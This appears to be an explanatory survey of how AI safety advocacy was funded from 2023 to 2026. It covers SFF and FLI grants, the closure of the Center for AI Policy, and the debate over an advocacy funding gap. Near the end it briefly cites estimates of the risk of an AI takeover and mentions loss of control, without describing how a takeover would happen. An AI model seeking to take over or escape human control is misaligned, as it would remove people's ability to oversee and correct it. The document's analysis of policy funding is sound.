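The share did not grow between 2024 and 2025, but more groups received substantial amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1.62 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's lobbying arm. This was three-quarters of the year's advocacy money, and the other four groups shared $511,000. In 2025 the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public on AI and promotes policy, got the largest grant, and the other three groups shared $1.67 million.

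A broader definition of advocacy gives a different result for 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had by then moved from research to public warnings, and SFF recommended $1.6 million for it, most of it conditional on matching donations. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the effects of technology on society, was due $468,000. With both included, advocacy's share of SFF's money rises from 11.5% in 2024 to 15.7% in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that only 86% of that year's money went to AI, so advocacy's share of the AI money was higher.

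It's less clear that SFF itself became more willing to fund advocacy. Several of these groups were new in 2023, so part of the increase reflects which groups existed to apply. The panel of recommenders also changed from year to year and grew from six people to twelve. Under SFF's method, one or two new recommenders who favour advocacy could produce much of the rise. Still, Tallinn deferred to the recommenders and let the grants stand.

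The 2026 round complicates the trend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists about $63 million in grants, of which PauseAI's global and German organisations received about $1.5 million, or 2.4%. None of the American advocacy groups from 2024 and 2025 is on the list, although SFF warns that it may not include the latest recommendations. The type of advocacy also changed. PauseAI, a protest movement, received $20,000 from Lightspeed in 2023, and in 2026 its global organisation was SFF's main advocacy grantee.

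Dustin Moskovitz was the second funder of the 2026 round, contributing about $29 million. He gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global and $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. His largest grant, $3.0 million, went to Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which had lost its Good Ventures funding two years earlier. Letting a panel choose may have demanded less of the attention that he said each unusual grant took. But the list names Moskovitz, not Good Ventures, as a funder of a protest group, which would have been surprising in 2024.

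### The Future of Life Institute as campaigner and grantmaker

By 2026 Vitalik Buterin regretted how FLI had used his gift, according to CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI policy war chest*. FLI had turned to large-scale political and cultural campaigning to counter the AI industry's lobbying, and Buterin feared that this could have authoritarian results. He had given the money without conditions, so he could not stop the campaigning.

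It is difficult to tell how much of the gift remains. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* lists assets of $537 million at the end of 2021. According to Grantable, which compiles tax filings, the charity reported $379 million of expenses in 2022 and had under $12 million left at the end of that year. It normally spends about $17 million a year, so most of the 2022 figure was probably a transfer to another body. FLI may therefore be much richer than its recent balance sheet suggests.

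FLI can lobby as a charity within the usual limits, and it also has a 501(c)(4), Future of Life Action and Research. According to Longterm Wiki, FLI spent $360,000 on lobbying, a small part of its total budget. It directs much of its advocacy at the public instead. In March 2026 it organised a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" with more than 150 organisations, including the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The signatories included Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader.

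In 2023, FLI gave about $1.5 million through SFF's panel, all of it to four groups that mainly do research and policy analysis. In 2024, it made 12 grants to other groups worth $6.3 million, a little over a third of its spending that year. These included general support for Encode, a sponsor of the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) gives the amount as $250,000 and describes the group as young people "mobilizing policymakers and the public". Encode is a 501(c)(4), a type of group FLI had not normally funded other than its own.

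In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for more work aimed at citizens. Its *2025 Grants* lists an investigative project on technology companies and governments, films and online videos about AI risk from the production company HITRECORD, a faith-based initiative in Utah, and a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project. These grants reached religious and conservative audiences while Good Ventures was still limiting its support for right-of-centre AI policy work. The list covers only some of FLI's grants, so it can't show what share went to persuasion, but it suggests that FLI was increasingly paying others to do the kind of advocacy it had done itself in 2023.

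### Individual donors

Individual donors matter more to 501(c)(4)s than to research institutes. Their main cost in giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity is the lost tax deduction. A donor who deducts gifts at a rate of 35% pays $6,500 after tax to give a charity $10,000, but the full $10,000 to give a 501(c)(4) the same amount, so the 501(c)(4) has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. This makes little or no difference to most Americans, because they take the standard deduction.

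Small gifts also help PACs, which can accept no more than $5,000 a year from one person and so need many donors to raise a large sum. A long list of contributors helps a lobbying group show lawmakers that it does not depend on one billionaire.

Advocacy groups are hard for small donors to judge, because much lobbying happens in private and a clumsy campaign can do harm. Donors with $100,000 or more to give could get personal advice from people in the field, while everyone else had to rely on public recommendations. One list that circulated among effective altruists in 2025 named Americans for Responsible Innovation, FLI, the AI Policy Network, Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US. Americans for Responsible Innovation and FLI already had large funders, so an extra gift to either probably achieved less. Informed donors tended to favour the AI Policy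 Network, which lobbies Congress on the national security risks of advanced AI, and the Secure AI Project, which works on state laws.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also began giving outside donors more help. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends gifts to organisations beyond what Tallinn was willing to provide. SFF also introduced matching pledges that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, could claim up to $1.39 million if other donors gave the same amount by the end of December.

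### New money in 2026

Several budgets grew quickly in 2026. Longview's published total of money directed rose by about $177 million in the first half of the year, nearly three times what it had directed in all of 2025. Macroscopic planned to give $100 million. Habryka started Lightcone Commons, which uses SFF's method to run four grant rounds a year and expected to distribute about $20 million in 2026. Its first backers included Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. None of these plans set aside a share for advocacy, but the method Lightcone Commons uses has favoured advocacy.

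People in the field also expected large donations from Anthropic's staff. The company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that donors should still give early, because organisations need small grants to get started before they can use large ones. This applies strongly to lobbying groups, which take years to build relationships with lawmakers. But shares that staff have put into donor-advised funds will be difficult to spend on lobbying. Some donors may also hesitate to support campaigns against the company that made them rich, while others may think that advocating for regulation is the best use of their money.

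The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expected to spend about $250 million on making society more resilient to AI in 2026. Its priorities include biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. Its wealth depends on the company's success, so its spending is a poor measure of how willing independent donors are to pay for advocacy.

Companies and investors supplied much larger sums for elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to federal candidates. The network opposes state AI laws and candidates who support strict regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million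 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart helped to found Public First Action.

Anthropic's gift was about six times what SFF recommended for advocacy groups in 2025. It came from a company with a direct interest in how AI is regulated, so counting it with the philanthropic grants would make AI safety donors look much more willing to fund political work than they were.

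## The dispute over an advocacy funding gap

In 2025, while technology investors were funding super PACs, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed because it could not raise its annual budget of $1.6 million. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that the closure was part of a wider pattern in which AI safety donors give far too little to advocacy compared with research. This claimed "advocacy funding gap" is hard to test because the spending figures are incomplete and people disagree about how much good advocacy does.

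### A lobbying group runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. In its launch announcement, CAIP reported that its first money had come from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and that it already needed more. It wanted a federal authority that could license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware behind them and shut down development in an emergency. While many other groups were building up influence to use later, CAIP lobbied for a specific bill straight away and told lawmakers openly that it was worried about extinction.

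CAIP averaged about six full-time staff and held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. It also endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed supporter of one that would have funded customer checks at companies selling synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe wrote that his staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings would cover only about 50 people over the whole period, so CAIP probably knew a small set of offices well.

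CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising the money for that person's salary took one. He had ten staff by January 2025. Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half. By May, Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, the crowdfunding site Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang had all turned him down. He appealed to the public that month with about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month, but the appeal failed.

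### Why the funders declined

The funders gave only general reasons. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor choice.

A former employee who wrote about the closure put part of the blame on CAIP for hiring too quickly, placing people in jobs that did not suit them and lacking technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Thomas Larsen, the first chief executive, left in spring 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and wanted to do research and forecasting instead.

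Green-Lowe thinks donors read far too much into this departure. But he agreed with Larsen that CAIP would most likely fail, and defended it by arguing that even a small chance of success was valuable. At least one major donor tried to estimate how much good CAIP's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe did not see why this should count against CAIP, because he argued that its laws would do much more good than other groups' laws, though they were less likely to pass. Whether that favors CAIP depends on the size of each difference, since a law that would do ten times as much good as a modest one is still a worse bet if it is a hundred times less likely to pass.

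One commenter on the appeal argued for trusting the refusals because funders often know things about a group that they will not publish. A group that all the large funders have rejected is therefore probably worse than it looks from outside. The commenter added that some private donors are free to fund political work, and that the more constrained funders would presumably have recommended CAIP to them if it had been good but awkward to support.

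This argument is reasonable, but the eight refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the funders talk to one another and some relied on what third parties told them. One damaging report could therefore explain several refusals. Other commenters suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic and SFF still supported CAIP.

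The former employee had expected to blame CAIP's closure on a general dislike of advocacy, but gave CAIP's failings more weight after talking to several people who knew the funding world. None of them thought CAIP had done harm overall. Open Philanthropy and SFF were also funding other advocacy groups at the time. CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence of a funding gap, and the case for a gap rests mostly on figures for the whole field.

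### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counted the people working on AI governance in the United States and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and sorted people mainly by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher, for example, and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff by their organisation's work. He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors, full-time students and anyone working on recruitment or training. He did not publish the list because some groups avoid publicity, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

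Green-Lowe also left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to have to leave the field. Counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1. Some researchers also brief lawmakers, and he suggested allowing for this by assuming that they spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. He also excluded 64 researchers at three British organisations, whose work may be just as useful to American lawmakers. Including them would raise the ratio.

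| What the count includes | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's original count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| CAIP's ten staff added as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| CAIP's staff added, and part-time advocacy by researchers | 182.3 | 75.9 | 2.4 |
| Original count plus 64 British researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every version of the count, but the count does not show why. The ratio would be the same if donors were equally willing to fund both but few good advocates applied for money.

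Green-Lowe blamed the funding gap on grantmakers' backgrounds. He looked at the public profiles of AI safety staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, and counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 experts in political advocacy. A full expert needed several years of work in politics or government, including some experience of persuading people to take a political position. Only one person clearly qualified. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with minor experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total of 5. The 19 researchers were 15 clear cases, plus half each for the five borderline cases and three of the people with minor political experience.

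The result depends heavily on these weights. If the five borderline cases count as full experts, the ratio falls from 3.8 to 2.2. Green-Lowe also counted some recent graduates as researchers, and his borderline cases included vacant jobs at Longview. He could not include SFF's anonymous recommenders, which matters because SFF was the funder most open to advocacy.

Even so, few of these grantmakers had worked as professional lobbyists. It is unclear whether this affected their decisions, because a funder that already preferred research would also tend to hire researchers. Most of the funders sometimes consulted outside political experts, though Green-Lowe believed many of them were junior and new to Washington. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after deciding against CAIP, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June.

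### How much money goes to lobbying

The claim that advocacy gets less than 3% of AI safety money comes from the former employee's post about the closure. Public grant lists suggested a share below 2%, and someone familiar with the funding gave a best guess of 2.5%. Total AI safety spending was perhaps $800 million a year, so a 2.5% share would be about $20 million.

The estimate is very uncertain. The former employee thought total spending could be between $400 million and $2 billion, and was 90% confident that lobbying's share was between 1% and 15%. Combining the extremes gives a range of $4 million to $300 million for lobbying. The estimate also covers only direct advocacy of the kind that 501(c)(4)s do, so it leaves out much public advocacy, such as media campaigns and local organising by charities.

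Staff numbers provide a rough check. At CAIP's budget of $160,000 per employee, Green-Lowe's 55.75 advocates would cost about $9 million a year. CAIP paid below the market rate, so $20 million is plausible, but $300 million looks far too high.

Green-Lowe counted 3.6 governance researchers for every advocate, so advocates make up 22% of the governance staff in his count. Lobbying's share of all AI safety money is much smaller, at 2.5%, because that total includes technical research, which he left out. If all 202.5 governance researchers became advocates at CAIP's cost per head, lobbying's share would still be about 6.5%. Anyone who thinks 2.5% is far too low therefore has to argue for less technical research or for new money, as well as for fewer policy papers.

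### Whether advocates should outnumber researchers

Green-Lowe argues that governance research is useful mainly because it makes advocates more effective, so there should be more advocates than researchers. He compares the field to a building site, where a crew of 1,000 can spare a full-time surveyor but a crew of two cannot, because the surveyor's value depends on how many builders use the survey.

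To test this, suppose that A advocates and R researchers produce results proportional to A^a × R^b, where a and b measure how strongly results grow with the size of each group. If the total number of staff is fixed, the best ratio of advocates to researchers is a to b. Green-Lowe assumes that advocates' results grow roughly in line with their numbers, which would make a close to 1. If doubling the number of researchers improves results by about 40%, b is 0.5 and the best ratio is two advocates for every researcher. But if lawmakers quickly run out of attention, a might be only 0.2, and with b unchanged the best ratio would be 2.5 researchers for every advocate.

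How close an activity is to the goal therefore does not determine how many people it needs. A trial, for example, may need ten people to prepare the case and one to argue it. But Green-Lowe's assumption seems fair for lobbying in 2025. CAIP had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, so there was probably plenty of room for more.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a policy is harmful, in which case extra advocates make things worse. Green-Lowe listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or promoted to lawmakers. One commenter thought only four of them were clearly good. Easier visas for AI researchers, for example, might also help spies. On this view, the field should discard most ideas before anyone lobbies for them. Green-Lowe agreed that the field should have many more ideas than bills,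 but thought that proposing an idea should take much less work than drafting a law. Proposing ideas does take less work, but finding out which of the eleven are safe to promote could take a lot of research.

### The risks of paying for more

Failed research usually wastes only money, but bad advocacy can make AI safety a partisan cause or lead to a flawed law. Full repeals of federal laws are rare, averaging less than one per Congress. Green-Lowe chose to focus on Congress partly because its laws last, but this also makes mistakes more damaging. The former employee suggested giving laws an expiry date, and noted that CAIP had courted both parties and that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. These precautions are sensible, though a funder would still have to judge whether a particular group was skilled enough to avoid making things worse.

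Quiet work carries political risks too. In December 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, called public argument possibly necessary but far from sufficient. He took the danger seriously. Since 2010, his own reasoning had led him to expect that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he was less sure once he took other people's views into account.

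In his reply, Oliver Habryka named President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a major cause of polarisation over the risk of extinction. He was least confident about this example, and he agreed that a lot of unglamorous policy work was necessary. But if he is right, funders cannot avoid political risk just by choosing discreet grantees.

Some funders also worry that a weak group will use up time that lawmakers would have given to a better one. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, so a wasted meeting could be a serious loss. But the former employee thought that meetings mostly create interest. For instance, Representative Bill Foster toured a CAIP demonstration of AI risks and has since attended other AI safety events. This is weak evidence, because Foster is only one congressman and was already willing to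 attend the demonstration.

There may also be too few good advocates to hire. Most people who lobby for AI safety have more than ten years' experience, and in 2025 no fellowship trained newcomers for the work, compared with more than ten for researchers. CAIP offered lower salaries in 2024, but Green-Lowe wrote that the candidates tended to have "serious and obvious problems". More money would have helped CAIP attract better candidates, but it would not quickly produce experienced lobbyists who also understood AI risk. Yet a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience reported finding only one or two suitable vacancies in about a year of looking. Both accounts could be true if few groups can afford to train people.

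If CAIP spent about $2 million in total, a figure Green-Lowe has used, each meeting cost roughly $5,000 and each accepted edit to a bill about $670,000. No one can tell whether this was good value, because the bills failed and CAIP was partly preparing for a future crisis in which Congress might want a plan.

Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring systems. He had spent five years helping counties score applications for homelessness services, where a programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised. According to him, the five large AI safety funders applied no formal criteria to most governance applications. With a scoring system, CAIP would at least have known what the funders expected. But unlike an apartment, a meeting is useful only if it changes something, so funders who rewarded meetings could end up paying for many that achieved nothing.

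### The case for advocacy in 2026

Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes reviews of the groups he considers, concluded in 2025 that policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research. He wants a global ban on superintelligence until someone can show it is safe. He does not expect the campaign for a ban to succeed, but he thinks the other plans are worse. His favourite charity was PauseAI US, partly because it organises letters to Congress. He had reviewed research on protests and become fairly confident that peaceful ones help, though the best evidence came from nationwide protests much larger than PauseAI's.

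Dickens does not think tax law explains most of the shortage. Several charities that do advocacy can legally take foundation money, and he believes they are short of funds too. This suggests that the preferences of large donors matter more than the extra cost of giving to a 501(c)(4).

Some of the evidence in this debate was gathered carelessly. One 2026 appeal for 501(c)(4) donations said that only three of the 158 AI safety grants Coefficient Giving made in 2025 were for policy. That count came from searching the list for the word "policy", and a commenter named five more policy grants worth over $1 million each. The same appeal compared more than $100 million of lobbying by the AI industry with $310,000 by "the biggest AI safety c4". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies on AI safety, has spent about $2.1 million, though this is still far less than the industry has spent.

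The fullest recent argument is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), written by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, who acknowledges an interest in the outcome. It reuses Green-Lowe's ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate and proposes one advocate per researcher, or even three. In the writer's experience, many senior policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned "takeover", although about 7% discussed loss of control in some form.

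The post also responds to the worry about crowding. It cites research on doorstep conversations about political issues, in which ten minutes of careful discussion shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount. It argues that one meeting with a minister's adviser will therefore do little, that several groups may need to repeat the same message, and that funders are wrong to reject a group on the grounds that another already covers the same institution.

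To show what political will is worth, the writer cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to 19%. These guesses make political will look extremely valuable, but they do not show how much of it a grant to a lobbying group would produce. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. AI improved so much over those years that it is hard to say how many of these members the advocates persuaded.

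People who lead AI safety organisations increasingly seem to agree that advocacy needs more resources. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting about threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees to choose up to three areas that should get significantly more resources. Among the 58 people who answered, advocacy was in the top group, along with policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, which the critic guessed represented about 30% of thinking in the field. In their memos, attendees broadly agreed that the main constraint on AI safety was talent, not funding, which complicates the case for more money.
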